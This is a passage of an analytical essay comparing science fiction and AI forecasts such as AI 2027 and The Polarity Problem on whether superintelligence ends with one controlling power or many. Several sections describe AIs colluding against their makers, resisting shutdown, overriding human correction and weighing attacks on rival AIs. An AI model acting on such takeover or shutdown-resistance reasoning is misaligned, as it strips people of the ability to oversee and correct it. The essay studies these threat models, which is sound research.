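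The race ending of *AI 2027* is closest to *Colossus*. In both, an arms race leads two governments to give weapons to AIs, and the AIs then side with each other. Jones's machines have a simple reason to join, since each exists to protect its country from the other. But he doesn't explain how either could know the other wouldn't cheat. In *AI 2027*, the jointly designed Consensus-1 solves that problem. It also preserves some of what each AI wanted, whereas in Ellison's story only the killing remains from the three countries' war aims.

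The governments also behave differently. Jones's leaders try to stop the merger, and the machines force them to allow it. The leaders in *AI 2027* sign a treaty that brings about the merger because they believe their AIs are loyal. This is a more plausible way for AIs to win, since people who are openly threatened know whom to fight. The resemblance alone doesn't show that Kokotajlo and colleagues borrowed from Jones, because anyone writing about AI and an arms race between two countries is likely to start with two machines.

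### Four machines with one aim

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines together have the effect of a single ruler without merging. Each plans the economy of one of the world's four Regions, and a human, Stephen Byerley, serves as World Co-ordinator. Small things have been going wrong, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. Byerley visits the head of each Region and comes to suspect that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions.

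Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, gives Byerley a different explanation. The Machines expect some people to disobey and allow for it in their calculations. They are causing the small failures themselves to move their opponents out of important jobs with as little harm as possible. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and the Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. They now protect humanity by protecting their own position. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

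Byerley investigates four Machines, one in each Region, but they never become rivals because they all follow the same law and have nothing to bargain over. Byerley keeps his title, while the Machines enforce their decisions without announcing them. This arrangement depends on all four understanding harm to humanity in the same way. If one gave slightly more weight to its own Region, the world would have four competing planners, each able to damage the others' economies.

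### One mind with nothing outside it

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, borrows Asimov's laws. An early version of the novel's AI recites them to a reporter and credits Asimov. When the reporter asks what would stop someone else from building a computer without the laws, the AI can only answer that its creator, Lawrence, would have no part in it.

The question never comes up again, because no second AI has time to appear. Prime Intellect, the finished machine, runs on ten million processors that communicate through a newly discovered physical effect, which it learns to use to move matter. While exploring a nearby hospital, it finds a 106-year-old woman dying of a morphine overdose. The First Law requires it to act, so it restarts her heart and removes her tumours. It needs more computing power to keep her alive, so it copies its circuits into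 spare silicon and becomes nearly ten times as powerful in about twenty minutes.

Williams specifies that the new hardware is an extension of Prime Intellect, not a second one, so it avoids the alignment problem that held back Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. A general orders a nuclear strike on the site and says nobody can call it off, but Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one. Another general says it makes "Colossus look like a pocket calculator", though he could mean Jones's machine or the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War.

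The Second Law requires Prime Intellect to obey people only when the First Law allows it, and Prime Intellect decides when that is. Lawrence therefore can't correct it. In his later essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams called this Lawrence's real failure. The machine goes on to give everyone immortality and practically anything they ask for. On the website for his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams describes a future with no war, sickness or fear "and nothing to do."

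The characters in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* have no enemy to fight and no unmet needs, so they look for a reason to live. Williams wrote that the book is really about people, and that power doesn't make them happy. He had seen this among professional card counters, who found winning their first million an adventure and their second a grind. Near the end, Prime Intellect collapses and leaves Lawrence and Caroline, the woman from the hospital, young again, mortal and alone on an empty Earth. They light fires, hunt rabbits and cross the Rocky Mountains on foot, and Caroline is happy because there is always something she has to do next.

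Williams thought a real superintelligence would very likely run into physical limits that Prime Intellect doesn't have, and would therefore make mistakes. Prime Intellect's sudden rise, which leaves rivals no time to catch up, also depends on invented physics. For these reasons, the novel isn't a forecast of a single all-powerful AI.

### Minds that stay many

Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a civilization of about thirty trillion people and a great many *Minds*, AIs far more capable than humans that run its ships and artificial worlds. He told Roberts in a 2010 interview that he had begun imagining it by the 1970s at the latest. In his essay *A few notes on The Culture*, which first appeared online in 1994, he argued that no single power rules the Culture because living in space makes empires hard to hold together.

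An army can besiege a rebellious town on a planet. A ship or space habitat is harder to besiege because it has to be nearly self-sufficient to survive, and it can leave. An empire could destroy it, but would then lose whatever it produces. Killing rebels also tends to create more of them. Banks admitted that an empire might crush the first breakaway habitats, but he expected others to keep trying, and only one would have to succeed.

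As an added illustration, suppose an empire crushes nine rebellions in ten. The chance that it crushes 22 in a row is

0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 10%

so the rebels will probably succeed in the end. But if a conqueror could make its rule permanent, the free habitats would have to win every time too. If the chance of such a conquest were 1 percent per century, the Culture would have a

0.99<sup>90</sup> ≈ 40%

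chance of lasting the nine thousand years that it has existed in the books. Banks's argument therefore needs freedom to be more durable than empire. He gives one good reason why it might be. Each of the Culture's largest ships carries everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do, so a conqueror would have to catch all of them. On the other hand, an empire with obedient AIs in charge of every ship's air supply would have much less trouble with rebels.

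Banks also argued that although a self-copying machine could turn the whole universe into copies of itself, any self-respecting AI would find this boring. The Minds would, because their designers, who are mostly other Minds, make them curious and fond of life. But intelligence doesn't guarantee such boredom, and Clippy, the AI in Gwern Branwen's story, wouldn't feel it.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture, every citizen, human or machine, has one vote, and machines usually carry out the result. There are no laws, but a drone follows each murderer for life to prevent another killing. If someone leaves to become emperor of a backward planet, Contact, the section that deals with other civilizations, follows them. Banks described the status of humans on the Culture's ships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites." The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* reads the Culture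 as liberalism on the largest possible scale, but also describes the Minds, its superintelligent machines, as governing the worlds where its citizens live.

Having many Minds lets Banks write about politics among them, in which humans can have little part. When the Culture had to decide whether to go to war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately. The losing side declared itself neutral, and much of it never fully rejoined. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war with a cruel species called the Affront, and other Minds try to find out what is going on. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska calls the machines the novel's protagonists and quotes another critic's remark that they play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

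Dan Simmons gave humans a larger part in *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). The AIs of the TechnoCore broke away from human control centuries earlier, but they still advise the government of the human Hegemony and run the doorways that connect its planets. They have split into three factions. The Stables want to keep living alongside humans, and the Volatiles want to get rid of them. The Ultimates want to build an Ultimate Intelligence and would sacrifice everyone else for it, including other AIs.

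The Ultimates want to build a successor AI that, like Consensus-1, would replace many minds with one. But Consensus-1 settles a dispute between its makers, whereas the Core's factions are fighting about the proposed Ultimate Intelligence itself. The split also helps the humans, who learn about the danger partly because one AI tells them about the others, as Tom Davidson hoped a real AI might inform on a plot. If the Core had been a single mind, it would have had little reason to explain itself. After learning of the danger, the Hegemony's leader destroys the doorways, and with them the network on which the Core depends.

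In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), competition has gone so far that humans can no longer take part. "Weakly godlike intelligences" are taking apart the inner planets and Jupiter to build computers. They trade under Economics 2.0, a system more efficient than any human market, but joining it requires brain alterations that would leave little of the human behind. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) starts from the usual view that an economy exists to meet human needs. Economics 2.0 no longer serves that purpose, which makes it an early fictional counterpart to Critch's production web.

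The surviving humans live in balloon cities on Saturn, where money still exists and the basics are free. Their laws forbid owning nuclear weapons and forming limited liability companies. They also hold an election, which matters a great deal to them but can't bind the new intelligences, which they call the Vile Offspring. Amber Macx, who has seen the ruins of an alien civilization that went through the same process, wants everyone to build a starship and leave. She thinks they have at most about 32 years before the Vile Offspring turn Saturn into computers as well. She loses to a party that wants to stay.

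In both Stross's and Banks's fiction, distance prevents one mind from ruling the galaxy, but the two differ on what happens to those who leave. Banks thought distance would protect people who break away, and in his version they keep up with those who stay. Stross's character Amber explains that most advanced minds stay close to their star because signals take so long to travel that anyone who leaves falls far behind.

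### Who commands and who enforces

| Work | Superhuman minds | Who commands them | Who can enforce rules on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | One, formed from two | Nobody | Colossus |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | One, formed from three | Nobody | AM |
| *Neuromancer* | One formed from two, and another near Alpha Centauri | Nobody, after the merger | Nobody tries to |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Four with the same aim | Byerley, in name | The Machines, quietly |
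| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, before the collapse | One | Everyone, within the First Law | Prime Intellect |
| The Culture novels | A great many | Nobody, though citizens vote | Nobody in the galaxy as a whole |
| The first two *Hyperion* novels | Many, in three factions | Nobody | Nobody |
| *Accelerando* | A great many | Nobody | Nobody |

Humans hardly ever command superhuman minds in these works, however many minds there are. In the forecasts, by contrast, a committee or a coalition often stays in charge. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, give a possible reason in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They surveyed 300 works, fiction and nonfiction, and found four hopes, each paired with a fear: long life and the loss of one's humanity, freedom from work and uselessness, satisfied desires and alienation from other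 people, and power over others and a machine uprising. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether people keep control, so there is less to fear in a story where they keep it easily.

All four pairs concern people and machines, not how machines treat one another. The number of minds still affects which fear a story can use. An uprising by one machine leaves people with a single ruler to resist, as in *Colossus*. People can become useless without any ruler, and in *Accelerando* a market makes them so. But one mind or many could meet people's every need and leave them wondering what to live for. The people of the Culture, who live among countless Minds, face much the same problem as those under Prime Intellect. Banks wrote that they would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty, so they take comfort in the good works that Contact does on their behalf.

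It is also hard to continue a story about a single all-powerful mind, and writers who try tend to introduce a second power. In Gibson's next novel, *Count Zero* (1986), the merged mind has broken into many, some of which appear to people as voodoo gods. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams described a planned sequel in which everybody wakes up back in Prime Intellect's world and two new characters succeed where Lawrence and Caroline failed. In Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years after the takeover, the human resistance disables the machine with help from Mars. The Martians then arrive in *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) and ask for half of the Earth's oxygen. Losing it would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

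## How the method of a scenario fixes its ending

A novelist needs no evidence to choose how many superintelligences a story has, but readers expect more of a forecast or a planning exercise. Some of these scenarios start with a fixed number of powers. Others work forward from the present, or come from exercises in which people play the governments and companies. Scenarios made in these different ways may end alike, but what we can learn from them about the future differs a lot.

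### Fixing the number in advance

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a set of five planning scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, fixes in advance whether each scenario has one leading developer or several. The other main variable is whether automated AI research leads to rapid progress. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, for example, a huge training run in 2027 disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other.

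The centre (CFG) began with 25 factors and kept nine, which it turned into yes-or-no questions. One was whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded the sets it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

CFG considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it, so even if six of the ten ended with several powers, that wouldn't make such an ending 60 percent likely. A policymaker can use the scenarios to check whether a rule designed for one leading developer would also work with five.

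The selection can still affect how dangerous each kind of world looks. CFG left out worlds where anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, even though it didn't think such worlds were unlikely. Since freely available models spread power, leaving these worlds out may make a world of many powers look more dangerous than it would be.

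Other endings changed during the eight months of drafting. The Arms Race scenario originally led to open conflict. Experts suggested that the rival powers might hold back for a long time instead, so CFG wrote both endings. It also gave the Takeoff scenario a more decentralized ending after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models. CFG consulted Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, among other experts, and used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power, so agreement between the two works isn't independent confirmation.

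In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a contest, with prizes of up to $100,000, for hopeful and plausible visions of the year 2045. The rules on its *Worldbuilding competition* page required that AGI had existed for at least five years without a major war, and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept "a steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium". All 144 teams, from 44 countries, had to include this balance, so their agreement on it is no evidence that it will happen.

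The contest could still show what a lasting balance would require, because each team had to explain, year by year from 2022, how three powers could live with AGI without one of them overruling the others. This rule applied to governments and did not set the number of AIs. *Core Central*, a second-prize winner by seven academics, has a single central AGI system, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the entries. Whether its world has one power or many therefore depends on whether we count AIs or governments.

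### Working forward from the present

Kokotajlo and colleagues used the opposite method for the race ending of *AI 2027*. They kept asking what would happen next, with help from about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Because they weren't aiming for a particular ending, the secret bargain between the American and Chinese AIs is evidence of what they believe.

It is weaker evidence of what will happen, because a story worked out this way depends on every step. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

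0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 11%

even though the writer was right to think each step likely. Longer stories do much worse:

| Chance of each step | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps | All of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Some steps don't affect the ending. The AI Futures Project wrote that much of its version with closer rivals would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because the speed of the takeoff matters more than its date. If three of the ten steps only set dates, the chance of the other seven all happening would be 21 percent.

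The 11 percent is also the chance of the whole story, and other stories can end the same way. Suppose the story ends with one power, and so do half of the futures that depart from it somewhere. The chance of one power is then

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5 ≈ 55%

If only a tenth of those other futures ended with one power, the overall chance of that ending would be about 20 percent. That chance depends mostly on futures the writer hasn't described, so even a careful single story can't establish the odds of one power versus many.

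Choosing the most likely event at each step can lead to the less likely ending. If there were a 40 percent chance that one company pulls far ahead, a 30 percent chance that several stay level, and a 30 percent chance that governments agree to share control, a writer who followed the most likely branch would end up with one power, although the chance of several powers is 60 percent. The dates in *AI 2027* have a similar problem. When it came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

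Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. Beyond that point they were guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than people, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The two AIs make their bargain in this last part, so the number of powers at the end depends on the least certain part of the forecast.

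For the slowdown ending, they asked instead what would most likely leave humans in control, which fixed part of the outcome in advance, much as the contest's rules did. That ending shows what they thought human control would require, but not how likely they thought that control was.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has bet that *AI 2027* won't be as accurate as *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo and colleagues get $800 if it is as accurate as of April 2028, and Kulveit gets $100 if it isn't. The bet is a good one for them if they think they have more than a

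100 / (100 + 800) ≈ 11%

chance of winning, and a good one for Kulveit if the chance is lower. Even if they win, the bet won't show that they were right about the ending, because the story runs well past 2028.

One way to find the decisive steps in a scenario is to make a new forecast after each step. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a workshop where people wrote five-stage stories that ended with superintelligence. In groups of three, they then discussed how likely humans would be to lose power if a story had come true up to a given stage. The same method would work for forecasting whether a scenario ends with one power or many. If a reader's estimate for a single power stayed near 50 percent after the first two stages and jumped to 85 percent after the third, the third stage would be the one to argue about.

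### Why a detailed ending sounds likelier

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but can make it feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

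The second figure should have been lower, because every future with an invasion and a break is also a future with a break. But the invasion gave people a reason for the break, and they judged how coherent the story was. Many of them had used scenarios in their own work, so experience with scenarios does not reliably prevent this mistake.

A reader of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake and think that a secret bargain, a gradual exchange of chips and a single power are together more likely than a single power reached by any route. One power controlling the world is hard to picture on its own. The bargain, the chip exchange and a jointly designed successor explain how it could happen, but each of them could fail to happen. Learning about a new route to a single power may still be a good reason to raise your estimate for that ending.

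Stories with one ruler may benefit more from this effect, since it is easier to follow how a single AI with a plan causes events than how a market with thousands of companies does. Andrew Critch partly avoided the problem by telling the production web story in several versions, so that its ending doesn't depend on one sequence of events.

Detail in a scenario is more useful to the people who work it out than to its readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by their co-author Scott Alexander, lists views that changed during the work, including the conclusion that people will fear AI for hacking before they fear it for biological weapons.

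### Letting players decide

A writer working alone has to guess what China would do next, while in a game somebody plays China and tries to do well. The best-studied game about advanced AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which grew out of free-form role-play at Oxford and Cambridge. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version, after 30 events.

In the structured version, two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. It also divides its research effort among the branches of a *technology tree*, which shows what each advance depends on. A facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at once, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four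 to five hours and can go in wildly different directions.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams repeatedly made international agreements, which then came under strain. Races made the world less stable, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the whole course of a game. The lessons come from the three senior facilitators' answers to a structured set of questions. They are experienced judgments about what rivals tend to do and don't include odds for how the real race will end.

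Some of the results also depend on the design. The game assumes a race among at least four powers, so the players don't decide whether to race. The technology tree helps determine how long a lead lasts, and the facilitator decides whether an attempt to seize power succeeds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players would be expected to see many of them.

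The AI Futures Project's exercises have produced moves that a lone writer might not think of. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned but refused to build superintelligence, because they didn't expect to be able to control it either.

Two of the later exercises suggest that starting conditions matter a lot. In one, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had these qualities, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and little to offer an American government that was determined to race, and it couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly, though the game started only about nine months before superintelligence. Two games are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a government that wants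 a treaty also needs something to bargain with.

In the game in which China wanted the pause, the number of AI powers depended on how the game distributed computing power. Thousands or millions of AIs might have had different goals, but the five largest groups controlled roughly 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Kokotajlo therefore thought it reasonable to treat the world as having one to four AI factions. With computing power spread more evenly, the same players might have faced a very different world.

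Players bring their own assumptions too. RAND, an American research institute, has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. After one series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential* that players who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. If organizers invite only people who expect such an advantage, a race may look unavoidable even if the rules allow other outcomes.

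Inviting other kinds of people helps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a crisis that the organizers had prepared. In Warsaw in 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adapted version of the *AI 2027* exercise. Great-power politics and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts, according to *AGI animals wargame*.

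The Warsaw result might reflect governments' real incentives, or it might come from a game built around great-power rivalry. To find out which, somebody could run the same game with players who doubt that AI will decide who rules the world, then have those players play again under different rules.

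## Which assumptions decide between one power and many

Some published scenarios share most of their assumptions and differ on one or two. Comparing them is rougher than running one game many times under different rules, but easier, because it doesn't require many willing officials. The last column of this table gives, in order, the number of AI systems that act, the number of people or bodies that command them, and the number of bodies that can enforce rules on everyone.

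| Work | Takeoff | Lead | Can people align AI? | Can AIs make binding deals? | Can states verify a treaty? | AIs / commanders / enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, takeover scenario | Fast | Longer than the decisive part of the climb | No | No peers to deal with | Not tried | One / none / one |
| The Sable story | Three years | Months, stretched by sabotage | No | Only with aliens, much later | Not tried | One / none / one |
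| *AI 2027*, race ending | Months | Two to three months over China | No, though AIs can | Yes | The chips, but not the AI's goals | One / none / one |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Months | Lost, but with five times China's computing power | Yes, in about three months | Yes | Only with an AI enforcer | Several / one committee / one for the treaty, one on Earth |
| *AI 2027* with closer rivals | Months | One month between US companies | Yes, at one company | Yes | At first, only by shutting down most chips | Several / a US-led government / one for the treaty, one on Earth |
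| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About a decade, by agreement | Kept small by treaty | Yes, after years of research | Left open | Mostly | Many / many governments, on policy / one, if the AIs act together |
| *Situational Awareness* | About a year | Up to three years | Yes | Not considered | Not until someone has won | Millions / one coalition / one |
| *The Age of Em* | Spread across the economy | Months, between cities | Not needed, since ems are human minds | Through ordinary contracts | World coordination is too hard | Many / many / none |
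| Critch's fastest story | About two years | Small | Only partly | They divide up territory | Governments act too late | Many / none / none |
| *A History of the Future* | More than a decade | Small, between two superpowers | Yes | They divide up territory | No | Vast numbers / two elites, on paper / none |

In every scenario where people fail to align AI, nobody commands it at the end. But alignment doesn't determine the number of enforcers, since some scenarios with aligned AI have an enforcer and others don't, and the same is true of scenarios with misaligned AI. Takeoff speed doesn't determine the number of enforcers either. The fast takeoffs end with at least one, but so does the slow takeoff in Plan A.

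The column on deals doesn't show an important difference in who enforces them. AIs agree to divide up territory in *AI 2027*, in Critch's story and in L Rudolf L's. In *AI 2027* they also build Consensus-1 to enforce the division, so the world ends up with a single enforcer. In the other two, each side guards its own share, and nobody can overrule the rest.

### Attack, defence and lag

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein derived the number of superintelligences from three lengths of time. *Attack time* is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower any rival without a defence. *Defence time* is how long a rival needs to prepare that defence. *Lag time* is how much later than the first AI the rival started. The first AI ends up alone if

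attack time < lag time + defence time

If the rival starts 15 days later and needs 3 days to protect itself, an attack that takes 10 days would succeed, but one that takes 30 days would finish too late.

Two AIs that start on the same day can still end up as one power if defending takes longer than attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought this likely in hacking when neither side invests much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one, there is a 1 percent chance that they find the same one, so the attack almost always works. If the defender finds and fixes 95 of them, the attacker's chance of success falls to 5 percent.

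The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model, although it was crucial in Bostrom's comparison of a project's lead with the duration of its takeoff. Both AIs have to complete the same takeoff before they can attack or defend, so its length delays them equally. This gives an odd result when the takeoff is slow. If it lasts five years, the rival is a month behind, and an attack takes two weeks, the first AI wins even though its rival has completed 59 of the 60 months by the time the first AI finishes.

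The result follows from assuming that a rival is helpless until it has finished its takeoff and prepared its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accepted that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the strength of the two sides affected the chance of a successful attack.

An AI that could win might also choose not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, the AI weighs its chance of winning against what it would lose by failing. If it values victory at 100, peace at 20 and failure at 0, it should attack when its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If retaliation lowered the value of failure to −80, that chance would have to be above about 56 percent. If failure were no worse than peace, any chance of winning would be enough.

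More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to beat them all. An attacker with an independent 80 percent chance of beating each of four rivals would beat all four only 41 percent of the time. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since a rival might strike while the AI is still preparing its own attack.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed that AIs would fight instead of bargaining, so they suggested keeping AIs uncertain about one another's abilities. Fearon's bargaining model implies nearly the opposite, because rivals who know each other's strength can more easily agree on terms and avoid a war. If AIs can make binding deals, keeping them uncertain could cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

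They also thought that successful bargaining would favour a multipolar outcome. In *AI 2027*, bargaining leaves a single enforcer, Consensus-1. The slowdown ending is still multipolar by their measure, because they count superintelligences and it has several.

Their argument that many AIs are safer, which gives each AI a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, depends on how many allies humans need. As an added illustration, take ten AIs whose values are independent:

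| Allies that humans need among the ten | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| One | 65% |
| Two | 26% |
| Three | 7% |

If each AI independently has a 10 percent chance of being an ally, humans are better off with ten AIs than with one if they need only one or two allies. If they need three, they are slightly better off with a single AI. Among a thousand such AIs, close to a hundred would almost certainly be allies, but that is enough only if a tenth of the AIs can protect humanity from the rest.

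Constant war between AIs could also kill humans as bystanders, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conceded that this might make a one-time gamble on a single AI safer. They did not recommend more AI projects, which would shorten the lag but also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such AIs or to catch a dangerous one in time. More varied AIs might also be harder to align with a single method. They were more confident about making attackers lose more when an attack fails. They also favored software that finds and repairs its own weaknesses, which would help against a lone misaligned AI too.

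### Matched pairs

The arrival of brain emulations before other human-level AI doesn't by itself favour one power or many. Hanson and Bostrom both considered this case, and both thought the world could contain many powers at first. They disagree partly because Bostrom looked beyond the year or two that *The Age of Em* covers. The rest of their disagreement is about whether a breakthrough would spread quickly, as Hanson expected, or stay in one place long enough to be decisive. In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, a city that kept a method to itself would get ahead by a factor of only about 1.4 in two weeks, but 64 in six months.

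Aschenbrenner agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence could overwhelm any country without it, but they disagree about whether people can control it. Aschenbrenner's scenario ends with a US-led coalition in charge, while Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story ends with an AI that nobody commands. Both have a single enforcer on Earth, so the assumption about control changes who rules but not the number of rulers.

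This pair is less closely matched than it looks, because the coalition leads by perhaps two years and Sable's makers lead by only a few months. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't predict that the AI will be alone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names Aschenbrenner and Amodei among those who take the pursuit of a decisive advantage seriously. It says the strategy may be fundamentally flawed because advanced AIs will probably have their own goals. But it also describes a route that avoids superintelligence, in which a developer builds AIs only as good as human workers, uses them to gain a large economic advantage, and perhaps turns that into stable control. If this worked, a single human power could emerge even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence. This route would presumably take longer, though, which would give rivals time to build their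 own AI workers.

Both sides of this pair also assume that overwhelming strength leads to control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same assumption when it compares a country with the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and still left both countries without getting what it wanted. Voters, allies and concern for civilians limit how much force a democracy will use. A misaligned AI would have none of these reasons to hold back, so the assumption is more likely to hold in the Sable story than in *Situational Awareness*.

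The closest thing to an experiment is the retelling of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain's American rivals are one month behind instead of at least three, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. Most of the events of 2027 change, but the final number of powers is the same as in the original's slowdown ending, with several AIs, a US-led government on Earth, and Consensus-1. The lead therefore seems to matter less here than an assumption in both versions that AIs can build an enforcer no side can cheat. A better test would keep the one-month lead and make such an enforcer impossible.

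Veld, who wrote most of the retelling for the AI Futures Project, gave little weight to the possibility that a closer race would reduce safety efforts. Veld's reason was that OpenBrain devotes only 3 percent of its computing power to alignment even in the original. In the retelling, NeuroMorph raises its share from 4 to 9 percent after the hospital deaths, and Elaris eventually devotes 20 percent. If competition had pushed every company's share towards zero, there might have been no Elara-3 to bargain for humans, and the story could have ended more like the race.

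Veld also considered a struggle between a trustworthy AI and a misaligned one. The trustworthy AI can tell the truth about itself and expect human support, including computing power, but it may have to obey laws and wait for permission. The misaligned AI can act at once, and it benefits in every field where attack is easier than defence. For simplicity, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave both AIs the same attack and defence times. If aligned AIs are slower, several powers could still survive, but the aligned one would be the most likely to fall.

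Katzke and Futerman wrote that the defining strategic choice for the United States is between a US-led project and joint control with China. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expect AI to be enormously powerful, but they choose differently because they disagree about verification, in particular how quickly a country that cheated on a treaty could win. Aschenbrenner thinks it could win within months, so he picks the US-led project, which puts one coalition in command. The AI Futures Project thinks it would need more than a decade, so in Plan A it picks joint control, which divides power among many governments.

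### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI share the public lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Google was close behind in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that its Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1, while newer Anthropic and OpenAI models shared first place.

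One power can still emerge when two companies are tied. With no lag between them, the condition in *The Polarity Problem* reduces to whether an attack takes less time than a defence. If it does, whichever AI moves first wins, and neither company can know in advance which one that will be.

The gap between these companies and everyone else is also short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took models that anyone can download and measured how long ago a public closed model had first reached the same score. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. The other 29 days are the time since then, so a gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release.

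The gap between downloadable and closed models may be longer in the skills that matter most for an attack. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on cybersecurity in October and found that the best downloadable one performed as well as the closed leaders had six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't yet available for download, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

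None of this covers the models that companies haven't released. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Two companies with equal public scores could be months apart in private, and a government deciding whether to race would need to know that private gap.

The AI Futures Project abruptly changed its view of how fast AI will progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

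They changed their forecasts because of an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. That implies a speedup from AI of about

2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7

which Lifland and colleagues put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. By the same sum, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times, which covers both a mild boost and a strong one. Hong also found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee on realistic tasks from its own work, so help with research hasn't yet become replacement everywhere.

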